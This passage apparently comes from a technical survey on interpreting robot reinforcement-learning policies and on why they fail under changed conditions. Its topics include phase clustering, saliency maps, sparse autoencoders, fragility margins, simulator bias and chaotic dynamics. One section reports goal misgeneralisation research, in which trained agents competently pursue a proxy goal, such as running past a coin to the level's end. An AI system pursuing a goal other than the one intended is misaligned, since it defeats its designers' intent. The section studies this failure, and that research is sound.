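A single simple model may fit a policy badly because the policy does different things at different moments. Researchers can instead divide the stride into phases and fit a readable model to each. Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, tried this on HalfCheetah. They recorded 5,000 states from a policy trained with TD3, an actor-critic method that reuses old data. They compressed each state's 17 numbers into a point on a plane, then clustered nearby points.

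They chose the number of clusters that made the next cluster easiest to predict. The measure was the conditional entropy

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) log p(j | i)

where p(i) is the share of states in cluster i and p(j | i) is the probability that the next state lies in cluster j. H is zero if each cluster always leads to the same next one. The result was ten clusters, which pictures of the robot showed to be recognisable phases such as landing on the front leg, pulling the rear leg in and leaving the ground.

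The phases formed a cycle with a branch. From an airborne phase, the robot returned to the start of the short cycle 276 times and entered a longer cycle with an extra landing 244 times. Yasui and colleagues fitted explainable boosting machines to each phase and separately to the two outcomes at the branch. The body's pitching speed contributed more to the joint torques before the longer cycle than before the short one, and they concluded that the policy switches its behaviour according to this speed.

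The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion, because a body that rotates faster in the air will land differently even if the policy does nothing special in response. One could separate the two explanations by changing only the pitch speed that the policy receives as input, not the robot's real motion, and checking whether the robot changes cycles. The clusters also consist of robot states, not network activity, so they describe the gait that the policy and the physics produce together.

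The models for the separate phases had R² values ranging from 0.61, for the front leg's landing, to 0.90. Yasui and colleagues attribute the poor fits to sudden impact forces that smooth curves can't follow. Part of the reason may be that actions vary less within one phase than over the whole stride, so the same error gives a lower R².

The method didn't transfer unchanged to other bodies. When Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, applied it to a four-legged and another two-legged simulated robot, it found no consistent phases. They therefore clustered each state together with its action, the next state and the next action, and introduced a new measure of regularity:

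C = Σᵢ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) · maxⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i, Pᵢᵢ is the probability of staying in that phase at the next step, and Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving to phase j. With the new method, the average C rose from 0.17 to 0.46 on the four-legged Ant and from 0.78 to 0.85 on HalfCheetah. On the two-legged Walker2D it rose only from 0.007 to 0.023.

The low C for Walker2D could mean that the phases are irregular, which would be a failure, or only that they are long. If every phase lasts seven steps on average and always leads to the same next phase, C is only 1/7 × 1/7, or about 0.02, even though the gait is perfectly orderly. The number of phases also varies between runs. On HalfCheetah, the original method first found ten phases, but it averaged eight over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

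Both studies used five ordinary episodes per policy. A next test would be to add a load and check whether the same phases appear and the branch still depends on pitch speed.

### Hiding part of the picture

To examine the network itself, researchers change something in its input or inside it and observe the effect. For policies that use a camera, a common tool is the saliency map, which marks how strongly each part of an image affects the output. Dai and colleagues made such maps by occlusion. They covered a small disc of the image, ran the network again, and recorded how far its output moved:

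S(m, n) = ‖F(x) − F(xₘₙ)‖

F(x) is the network's output for the full image, and F(xₘₙ) is its output when the disc at (m, n) is covered. Repeating this across the image gives the map.

An occlusion map depends on what fills the disc. The usual choice is a blur, but when Dai and colleagues used one, some of their policies seemed to respond to the blurred spot as if it were the target to reach. The team then filled the disc from an average of many camera images, so that the map showed roughly what would change if the object weren't there. They had also tried two gradient-based methods, which gave quite different maps, and preferred occlusion because its maps looked the most interpretable. That reason is subjective, and a map that looks sensible can still be wrong.

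Their study is unusually useful because they also measured what the policies could do. They trained a Fetch arm and a Jaco arm, an assistive arm with six active joints, to reach a red ball. All the policies saw a small camera image, and half also received the arm's joint readings. Half were trained with visual randomisation, which changed the colours and textures of everything except the ball at every step but left the physics the same. The two arms, two kinds of input and two kinds of training made eight groups, each with five separately trained policies.

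The table gives the share of targets reached with the simulator's default visuals and after four changes:

| Arm and inputs | Randomised training | Default | Red cube added | Dim light | Reflective surface | Camera moved 20 cm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch, camera | No | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | No | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
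| Fetch, camera | Yes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| Fetch, camera and joints | Yes | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Jaco, camera | No | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | No | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Jaco, camera | Yes | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Jaco, camera and joints | Yes | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

Randomisation mostly helped, especially with an added object or a reflective surface. It helped little when the camera moved, a change that randomised training had never included. In dim light, the Jaco policies trained with randomisation did worse than those trained without it.

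Most surprisingly, the Jaco policies that had randomised training and only a camera reached nearly every target under randomised visuals but only 65 per cent under the plain default ones. The plain scene evidently didn't lie comfortably inside the range of random scenes, although designers expect it to. The gap remained when Dai and colleagues kept the random colours fixed during each episode, so flickering colours weren't the cause. It closed when the policies also had joint readings.

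The policies may also be less resistant to the red cube than they appear in the table. When Dai and colleagues placed the cube in nine positions, their best Fetch policies trained with randomisation reached only about half the targets.

### When the maps disagree with the tests

In some cases, the saliency maps and the tests agreed. The map for the Fetch policies that had joint readings but were trained without randomisation showed that the image of the gripper affected their actions, although the joint readings already gave its position. When Dai and colleagues made the arm invisible, these policies reached no targets. The test isn't conclusive on its own, because the policies may have failed only because an image without an arm is unusual.

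In other cases the maps did not match the success rates. When the red cube appeared, success rates for the Jaco policies without randomisation fell by more than 70 percentage points, with or without joint readings. The map for the camera-only policy showed a strong response to the cube, but the map for the policy with joint readings showed hardly any. Among the Fetch policies with randomisation, the one whose map showed a response to the cube came from the group whose success rate fell less. Some of this mismatch may arise because the maps show the best policy in each group, while the success rates are averages over all five.

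Another, more basic reason to expect mismatches is that a map measures how one action changes when part of one image disappears, but the arm needs several good actions in a row to reach the ball. The arm can miss because of a small change that recurs at every step, yet it may easily correct a large change in one step. Dai and colleagues recommend using several methods together, which seems sensible, but only the tests measure what an engineer wants to know.

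### Switching parts off

Ablation removes a part of the network and measures the effect on the task. Dai and colleagues set the output of one image filter at a time to zero and ran the policy again. Ablation can expose errors in other methods. The image pattern computed to activate one filter most was almost blank, yet removing that filter reduced the success rate from 81 to 72 per cent. The ablations didn't support their expectation that randomisation would make filters more interchangeable, so that removing one would matter less.

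To test the memory, they held its values constant at their average. Zeros would have been a poor choice, because a network may never encounter an all-zero memory and could fail for that reason alone. Holding the memory constant barely affected most policies trained on fixed visuals, such as the Fetch policies with joint readings, which went from 1.00 to 0.99. Randomised training made the policies depend on their recent history, so the same kind of policy dropped from 1.00 to 0.84, and its camera-only counterpart from 0.98 to 0.66.

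Dai and colleagues also compared the internal activity across the different test scenes. They call activity "entangled" if the patterns from different scenes, such as a dim one and a bright one, overlap too much to separate. In the memory layer of the Jaco policies with joint readings, randomisation roughly doubled the entanglement score, from 0.66 to 1.37. The increase is consistent with robustness, because a network whose activity is the same in two scenes will also act the same in both. But it makes the activity harder to interpret, because the more similar the activity is across scenes, the less an observer can learn from it about the scene the robot is in.

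### What does one neuron respond to?

*Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) uses "disentangled" in a different sense, to describe a network in which each neuron corresponds to one behaviour, such as recovering from a slip.

One method uses a decision tree to find out what a neuron responds to. Researchers run the policy, record the neuron's output and the robot's physical state at every step, and fit a tree that predicts the output from the state. Each path through the tree is a readable condition. For a neuron in a policy that swings up a pendulum, one path might mean "hanging to the left and turning clockwise". A second model then predicts the path from the neuron's output, so an observer can read the condition from the neuron while the robot runs.

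To score a whole network, they use the mutual information I, which measures how much a neuron's output reveals about whether a condition k holds. Apart from a correction for conditions that overlap, the score for k is

[I(best neuron; k) − I(second-best neuron; k)] / H(k)

where H(k) is the uncertainty about k beforehand. It is 1 if one neuron fully reveals the condition and the others reveal nothing. Wang and colleagues trained several kinds of small network with PPO to balance the pendulum and run as HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the best average score was 0.22 and the others were between 0.15 and 0.19. Even in small networks, then, several neurons usually carry information about the same behaviour. Networks for steering a simulated car scored up to 0.39, but those learned from recorded examples, without reinforcement learning.

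Networks with higher scores also tended to have shorter explanations. This supports the score only modestly, because Wang and colleagues computed both from the same decision trees. They didn't ask people to read the explanations in these experiments, and relied instead on an earlier finding that people take longer over larger ones.

In one HalfCheetah policy, a neuron's activity followed the phases of the gait. Another neuron was most active when the front foot came down too early and the robot was about to trip or flip over. Such a neuron could serve as a warning sign, but the decision trees show only that its activity accompanies tripping. Switching it off would be a way to test whether it helps the robot recover. The trees are also limited to the physical quantities that the researchers recorded. If they did not record the floor's friction, it will not appear in any tree, even if the neuron's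 activity depends on it.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates mixed signals

If several behaviours share the same neurons, a better unit of explanation might be a combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder looks for such combinations without being told what they mean. It takes the list x of a layer's activations and tries to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions u₁, u₂, …, called features, with as few of them active as possible:

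x̂ = c + f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … + fₘuₘ

Each fᵢ is zero or positive and measures how strongly feature i is active, and c is a constant. The form of the loss that Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give for training is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active.

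An example with two units shows why this separates signals. Suppose the layer's activations are often (0.8, 0.6) when the gripper is about to close. The autoencoder could rebuild them using one feature for each unit, with strengths 0.8 and 0.6, for a penalty of 1.4λ. Or it could learn the single direction (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and use it with strength 1 for a penalty of λ. The second penalty is smaller, so training tends to produce one feature for the closing gripper. The dictionary usually has more features than the layer has units, because a network can represent more quantities than it has units by mixing them across units.

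The features are unlabeled, so researchers usually look at the moments when a feature is most active, guess what those moments have in common, and then test the guess by forcing the feature on or off.

The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model with the same data, changing only those weights. In one case, autoencoders with 131,000 features shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the network's activity, not a complete list of what the network uses. Robot researchers who find a "gripper closing" feature should therefore check whether it also appears in a second autoencoder trained from different starting weights.

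### Features in vision-language-action policies

Most robot studies of this kind examine vision-language-action policies, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers start with a network trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. So most of this evidence concerns imitation learning. The autoencoder's loss does not depend on how the policy learned, so the method could in principle work on a policy trained with PPO. But a walking policy with 48 inputs has a very different kind of network, and findings from vision-language-action policies may not hold for it.

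Because autoencoders need a lot of data, which is scarce in robotics, Häon and colleagues used the network's vocabulary to interpret its neurons instead. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's running computation, and they looked at which words that vector makes more probable. They selected groups of neurons whose words were about speed and forced them on in OpenVLA, an openly available policy. On ten simulated tasks, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. This is good evidence that the neurons affect speed rather than just being active when the robot is fast. A policy trained from rewards alone has no vocabulary, so its neurons can't be named this way.

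In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced a layer's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the robot worked on simulated household tasks. OpenVLA normally succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts. With the replacement, its success rate fell to zero at one middle layer, even though the autoencoder reproduced 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations there. At the best layer, the rate was 35 per cent. With another policy, π0.5, success stayed above 95 per cent at every layer they tried.

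The likely reason is that OpenVLA picks each part of a movement from 256 fixed values, so a tiny error can change the choice to a neighbouring value, and these errors add up over many steps. Robots that failed typically stopped moving, and because the camera image then stayed the same, they never started again. As with the formulas that failed to produce walking, a close match at each step did not guarantee success over a whole attempt.

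Jin and colleagues then switched off single features while leaving the rest of the activations intact. They chose features whose activity changed at key moments of a movement, such as a grasp. In OpenVLA, removing one of the top five reduced the success rate from 68 to 49 per cent on average, while removing random features had almost no effect. In π0.5, removing features from the part that handles images and language changed the success rate by less than three percentage points, but removing top-ranked features from the part that generates movements reduced it to near zero in most cases.

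These features clearly matter, but their meaning is less certain. Features that Jin and colleagues had picked for one task reduced success on other tasks about as much, so many of them probably relate to general movement rather than a particular event. In another experiment, making either of two features 1.5 times as strong made the robot lift a bowl 6 or 7 centimetres higher and still finish the task, but they had picked one of the two at random.

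It is also unclear how many features apply beyond the recorded episodes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) distinguishes memorised features, which respond to particular episodes or objects, from general ones, which describe the current phase or predict a later one. Only the general ones could help explain what a policy does in a new setting. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier study by Swann and colleagues classed at most 10% of features as general, and fewer than 0.5% in OpenVLA.

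Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result depends on the procedure, because Swann and colleagues averaged the activations over each whole camera frame and named the features by hand. For MIND, their own method for detecting failures, Ahmed and colleagues fitted the autoencoder to each part of the input separately. They chose names by a fixed rule on one set of episodes and kept only those that were also accurate on others. Many names remained accurate from new starting positions and on a task the autoencoder had not seen. Of the methods in this section, MIND comes closest to testing the explanation itself under new conditions. However, a name that remains accurate in a new task could still become inaccurate with a much heavier bowl.

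## How does a change in conditions turn into a failure?

The balancing robot from the earlier sections is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when a policy for it fails. If x is its error, or distance from balance, then at each step

next x = 1.2x + bu, with u = −kx

where u is the action and k, called the gain, is the only number the policy has to learn. The strength of an action's effect, b, equals 1 throughout training. Putting the two formulas together gives

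next x = (1.2 − bk)x

so the error shrinks if the factor 1.2 − bk lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise it doesn't.

### Two policies with the same return

With b = 1, a gentle policy with k = 0.7 has a factor of 0.5, so each step brings the robot halfway back to balance. A strong policy with k = 1.7 has a factor of −0.5, so each step overshoots and leaves the robot half as far away on the other side. Both policies halve the size of the error at every step, so a reward based on that size gives them the same return from every starting point.

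The two policies are stable under very different conditions, though. A policy is stable when the factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires bk to be between 0.2 and 2.2. The gentle policy is therefore stable for b between about 0.29 and 3.14, and the strong one only between about 0.12 and 1.29. The table shows how an initial error of 1 changes over ten steps.

| b | Factor, gentle policy | Error size after 10 steps | Factor, strong policy | Error size after 10 steps |
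| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.79 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | −0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.36 | under 0.001 | −0.84 | 0.17 |
| 1.3 | 0.29 | under 0.001 | −1.01 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.15 | under 0.001 | −1.35 | 20.1 |

At b = 1.5, the gentle policy works better than it did in training, while the strong policy diverges. At b = 0.2, which could represent a heavy load, only the strong policy recovers. So the return in training does not single out one policy, and the better choice depends on which way b will change. A penalty on large actions would make training favour the gentle policy, even for a robot about to carry a heavy load.

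The strong policy also shows how a gradual decline can end abruptly. When b rises from 1 to 1.2, the robot takes about four steps to halve its error instead of one, but it still recovers every time. Just above 1.29, it stops recovering. A test that records only whether the robot falls would show no decline before that point, but measuring how quickly it settles would give some warning.

Changes in sensing act through the same loop. If the sensor reads too high by a constant amount c, the gentle policy settles at an error of −1.4c. If the reading arrives one step late, the gentle policy still recovers, but the swings under the strong policy grow by about 30 per cent per step. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, warns that the closed loop amplifies any mismatch between simulator and reality. The result can evidently range from a tolerable offset to a fall.

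### How little the return settles

In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) studied a system only slightly more complicated than the balancing robot. It has two state variables, and the policy receives a noisy measurement of one of them. They searched for a policy by adjusting its parameters from 30,000 random starting points, and the best one had a cost only 8.3 per cent above the theoretical minimum. Yet under that policy, the system becomes unstable if the strength of the policy's actions rises by about 1.1 per cent or falls by about 3.7 per cent. Two robots from the same production line could easily differ by that much.

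The optimal controller for this system is even more fragile, tolerating a rise of only 0.07 per cent, so better training could have made the policy more fragile. But the example is a worst case that the control theorist John Doyle devised to show that optimal controllers can have arbitrarily small margins. Optimal controllers that receive the full state are guaranteed to have good margins. Venkataraman and Seiler also calculated returns exactly from the equations instead of estimating them from attempts, as ordinary training does. Their result shows how fragile a nearly optimal policy can be, but not how common such fragility is.

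Policies that behave identically in training can behave differently when the task changes. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to imitate an optimal taxi driver in a small grid world, changing only the random seed. They checked every possible run exactly and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically while completing five jobs. They then gave five of these policies seven jobs instead, and the probabilities of success were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. The training data ended with the fifth job, so it didn't determine what the networks should do after that. These policies learned by imitation, but reinforcement learning also leaves a policy's behavior undetermined in situations the robot never encounters during training.

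Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained simulated robots to perform a task in several distinct ways, all with nearly the best possible return. They then added an obstacle, applied a force to a joint or disabled some motors, tried each way for one episode and kept the best. This worked better than the single policies they compared it with, which suggests that different changes cause different solutions to fail. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that choosing an algorithm by its training return led to the wrong choice when they altered the test conditions.

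### Unfamiliar states

The balancing policy applies the same gain to every error, but a neural network learns its responses mainly around the states it visits in training. A push, a heavier load or a slippery floor can take the robot outside that region, where the network has to extrapolate and training has never corrected its outputs. Its errors can then compound, as a distilled student's can, until the robot reaches a state from which the policy can't recover, such as lying on the ground.

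Unlike behaviour cloning, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the states that the policy itself reaches, including those that follow its small mistakes, so the policy learns to correct its usual errors. This helps less when new conditions produce different errors.

*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) describes simulated robots that failed outside the conditions they were trained in. The standard benchmarks start each episode in nearly the same pose and usually end it when the robot falls. The trained walker walked very well from the usual pose, but even small disturbances made it fall, and it could not get up again. A swimmer couldn't turn back after someone changed its heading. These policies were linear or nearly so, which shows that the problem can occur without a large network. When some training episodes began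 with the robot on the ground, the policies did learn to get up, but the researchers had also changed the rewards and the rules for ending an episode. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) likewise found that policies trained from a narrow range of starting states often fail in states they haven't visited.

Short tests can miss the problem. Suppose that each action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking the robot into unfamiliar states, independently of the others. Over the 50 actions of the puck task, the chance of this happening at least once is about 5 per cent. For a robot that walks for a minute at 50 actions a second, it is about 95 per cent. Entering unfamiliar states is harmless if the policy's next few actions bring the robot back to familiar ones.

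No policy can recover from some states. If the balancing robot's motors limit u to between −1 and 1, then with b = 1 no action can reduce an error of more than 5, because 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. If a heavy load lowers b to 0.5, the largest error the robot can stop from growing drops to 2.5, so a push that moves it to x = 3 makes it fall whatever it does. More training can't fix this, but stronger motors or a lighter load could.

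### Parameters the policy can't see

A controller given b could choose u = −1.2x/b and remove the whole error in one step. The policy doesn't observe b, but it could calculate b if it remembered the previous step. Suppose the error was 1, the action was −0.7 and the new error is 0.15. Then b = (1.2 − 0.15)/0.7 = 1.5, and the right action is now −0.12. A policy without memory can't do this calculation, and training only at b = 1 doesn't reward learning it, because b never changes.

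While b was constant, x described the situation completely. Once b can vary, a complete description needs both x and b, so the fully observed task becomes a partly observed one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) calls this an epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). "Epistemic" means that the hidden part is whatever the training data left uncertain.

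The definition starts from a belief P(M | D), a probability distribution over the environments M that the robot might face, given the training data D. Each episode draws one environment from this belief and keeps it fixed without revealing it to the policy. The policy's score is

the average of J(π, M) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

where J is again the expected return. If the belief is well calibrated, this score equals the expected return in use. The policy with the highest score is then the best one available given what the training data show.

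This policy can be quite different from the one ordinary training finds. Suppose 80% of pucks are light and need a gentle push, and the rest are heavy and need a hard one. The two kinds look the same, and the wrong push doesn't move the puck. A policy that always pushes gently makes the best single guess, but it will push a heavy puck forever. A policy that remembers its first attempt can push gently and then hard, wasting 0.2 pushes per puck on average. Without memory, the best strategy is to choose each push at random, pushing gently two-thirds of the time, which wastes 0.8 pushes per puck on average.

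Ghosh and colleagues tested the same idea with pictures of clothes. The program had to name the item, lost a point for each wrong answer, and could keep guessing until it was right. They trained it with DQN, a standard method for tasks with a fixed list of actions. On new pictures, the trained policy kept repeating the same wrong answer. Versions that changed their answer after a mistake did better on new pictures, although all versions did equally well in training, where they never needed a second guess.

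The best policy for new conditions may be one that is never the best in training. In one example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a map, which it can learn to do perfectly for every training zoo. Training therefore favours the map. But if the robot misreads more than 5 per cent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows works better there.

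Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for one of the possible environments can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for the whole belief. Making the policy's actions more random in every situation doesn't reliably solve this, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain each situation is. The proof covers the worst case and doesn't establish how large the loss usually is. A policy's score under the belief predicts its performance only if the belief gives realistic weight to the conditions that occur. If an engineer assigns no probability to a wet floor, the best policy under that belief may still slip on one.

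Memory can make a policy perform worse in new conditions. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) analysed policies trained on a finite set of video game levels. The history a policy uses to estimate hidden parts of the state can also reveal which level it is playing. For example, if only one level has two enemies before the first platform, the policy can recognise that level and play it from memory. They prove that such a policy can beat a more general one on the training levels but do worse on new ones. Training a robot on a small set of simulated terrains likewise rewards its policy for recognising each terrain.

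### Simulator errors and accidental cues

Training selects whatever scores well in the simulator, including actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong. Scores in simulation therefore overestimate how well the policy will perform on the real robot. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this "simulation optimisation bias". It arises even if the errors in the simulator's parameters average out to zero.

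Suppose two policies would each succeed 70 per cent of the time in reality, but the simulator overestimates or underestimates each one's success rate by 10 percentage points, with equal probability and independently. In three cases out of four, at least one policy will appear to succeed 80 per cent of the time. In the fourth, both will appear to succeed 60 per cent of the time. An engineer who picks the policy with the higher simulated success rate will therefore expect 75 per cent success on average but get 70 per cent. With ten such policies, the engineer will expect almost 80 per cent. Training compares a vast number of possible policies, so it has many chances to find one whose success rate the simulator overestimates.

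The definition of success can also be wrong. *Physical AI* gives the example of a simulated insertion task that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even if it wouldn't hold in a real fixture. Better physics or more varied training won't help if the policy is learning to satisfy the wrong test.

A policy can also come to depend on a cue that happened to accompany success in training. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), these cues are background features that change as the policy makes progress. Relying on them makes the training task easier but lowers the return in tests where the correlation with progress no longer holds.

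The policy's own habits can create such cues. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes a maze in which a signal at the start shows where the reward will be. A trained policy takes one of two separate paths depending on the signal, so from then on it can use its position instead of the signal to find the reward. If ice makes it slide onto the other path, it goes to the wrong place. Timers, postures and earlier actions can serve as cues in the same way.

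A robot arm could learn a similar habit. If the gripper always reaches the puck at the 20th action, a policy with a clock can learn to close the gripper then, without using the puck's position. If a worn motor later delayed the arm by three actions, the gripper would close before it reached the puck. The larger ANYmal policy receives earlier joint targets and the phase of a stepping rhythm, so it could have learned such habits, but having these inputs doesn't show that it did.

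### When the skill survives but the goal doesn't

In the failures described so far, the robot mostly loses its ability to do something useful. A policy may instead earn little reward under new conditions while still behaving competently, as if it had been optimised for a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and contrasts it with a failure of capability, in which the policy does nothing sensible.

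Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid obstacles and reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end. Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the two goals pose the same problem as the two gains.

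The ambiguity can take other forms. When a policy trained to reach a yellow line in a maze could choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another game, the policy earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

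Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation formally by comparing two probabilities for the path τ that a policy takes. p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path if the policy pursues some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability under an arbitrary policy. Goal misgeneralisation requires that the reward is low and that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. They calculated these probabilities for a small grid world. For the video games, they inferred the goal from the behaviour, which is less certain because several goals can fit the same path.

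Varied training doesn't prevent this failure if the intended goal still always coincides with another one. CoinRun's training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end. Placing it at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found the same failure in grid worlds under domain randomisation, and proved that training which only approximately maximises the average return can allow it.

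The distinction affects what an engineer should fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better predictions of the environment would reduce failures of capability but could make a system more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. A robot arm that drops the puck may need practice with heavier pucks, while one that carefully places the puck where the box used to be needs training with boxes in different places. All these experiments used games or grid worlds, so they show that the mechanism exists but don't measure how often it affects robots.

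### Small differences that grow

A policy can also be hard to predict when neither its goal nor its environment has changed. Suppose we start a simulated robot twice in almost the same state and compare the two runs. The maximal Lyapunov exponent λ₁ measures how fast they move apart:

λ₁ = the limit of (1/t) · ln(|sₜ − ŝₜ| / |s₀ − ŝ₀|)

where s and ŝ are the states in the two runs, the initial difference shrinks towards zero, and the time t then goes to infinity. Roughly, the difference grows in proportion to e^(λ₁t). If λ₁ is negative, nearby runs converge. For the balancing robot, λ₁ is the logarithm of the factor's size, which is −0.69 for both policies at b = 1 and 0.30 for the strong policy at b = 1.5.

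In that last case, the robot is unstable and its error grows without limit. In a chaotic system, nearby runs also separate exponentially but stay within a bounded region. To tell the two apart, one can measure an exponent for each independent direction in the state space and add them up. A positive λ₁ with a negative sum indicates chaos, because a small cloud of starting states stretches in at least one direction while its total volume shrinks.

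Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents in seven simulated control tasks. They trained three policies per task with each of SAC, TD3 and the model-based DreamerV3, then tracked differences of 0.0001 for 1,000 steps. SAC and TD3 produced stable motion in the three simplest tasks, which involve moving a point or balancing a pole on a cart. All three methods produced chaotic motion with a two-legged walker and a running cheetah. DreamerV3 produced mild chaos even in the simple tasks, so training with a model of the environment doesn't remove the problem.

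The table gives DreamerV3's results. The last column is an estimate of how many steps a difference of 0.0001 takes to grow to 1, assuming it grows at the average rate throughout.

| Task | Return (maximum 1,000) | λ₁ per step | Steps from 0.0001 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point mass | 870 | 0.033 | 280 |
| Cart-pole, balance | 979 | 0.025 | 370 |
| Cart-pole, swing up | 781 | 0.015 | 620 |
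| Walker, stand | 973 | 0.169 | 55 |
| Walker, walk | 949 | 0.161 | 57 |
| Walker, run | 646 | 0.135 | 68 |
| Cheetah, run | 738 | 0.034 | 270 |

*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls 1/λ₁ the Lyapunov time and treats it as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. For the walking task, that would be only about six steps. In practice, knowing the starting state more accurately extends the horizon, but slowly. Measuring the walker's state ten times more accurately would add only about 14 steps of useful prediction.

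A chaotic policy can still perform well. The walking policy earned 949 out of 1,000, so it usually walked well even though nobody could predict its exact pose a few seconds later. But in the walker and cheetah tasks, the rewards were chaotic too. With a SAC policy, walker runs whose initial torso angles differed by 0.0005 degrees diverged after about 50 steps and ended with quite different total rewards. A policy with a good average reward can therefore have some bad runs that no practical measurement of the starting state would predict.

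Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to the policies because λ₁ was zero when the robots took no actions. This comparison is weaker than it seems because a walker that takes no actions presumably ends up lying on the ground. A hand-designed walking controller would have been a better baseline. Other learned gaits, such as those of Rush and colleagues' simulated ANYmal robots, recover from at least some disturbances.

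A later experiment supports the view that training leaves stability partly to chance. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, note that the reward for a walking humanoid depends only on the height, angle and speed of its torso. It doesn't penalise a difference in arm swing between two runs unless the difference eventually affects the torso. They trained the SAC policies further with a reward for following one successful run in all observed dimensions. On the humanoid walking task, λ₁ fell from 0.192 to 0.003 while the return rose slightly, from 920 to 940, so policies with similar returns can evidently differ greatly in sensitivity.

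The results for PPO were less clear. The extra training raised λ₁ slightly on the walker's walking task, and the PPO humanoids had barely learned to walk. These experiments also disturbed only the robot's state and kept the physics fixed, whereas a new friction coefficient would affect the robot at every step. A high λ₁ is a reason to expect problems after such a change, but a low λ₁ doesn't guarantee that the policy will still work well.

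Chaos also makes the policy harder to adjust. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that when the dynamics are chaotic, the return can be a fractal function of the policy's weights, rough at every scale, even if nothing in the task is random. Slightly retraining a policy for a new load may therefore change its return by a large amount.

### Contact

Contact between the robot and the world can turn a small change into a large one in a single step. A robot whose foot clears a stone by a millimetre keeps walking, but it trips if the foot is two millimetres lower. In most other phases of the stride, that difference would hardly matter.

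Friction creates a similar threshold. Suppose a gripper presses on an object from both sides with a force of 10 newtons. It can hold the object as long as the friction supports its weight:

2 × friction coefficient × 10 ≥ mass × 9.8

To hold a 0.7-kilogram object, the grip needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.34. It works equally well at 0.9 and 0.4, but at 0.3 the object slips. The strong balancing policy settled more slowly before it failed, but here neither the success rate nor the time the task takes shows that failure is near. An engineer would have to measure how close the grip is to slipping.

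It is less clear how much contact contributes to the chaotic motion. The walker and the cheetah depend on contact with the ground and have 18 state variables each, while the point mass and the cart-pole hardly involve contact and have only four, so comparing them can't show whether contact or the number of state variables is responsible. DreamerV3's chaotic control of the cart-pole shows that contact isn't necessary for chaos.

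## How large are the failures when policies are tested?

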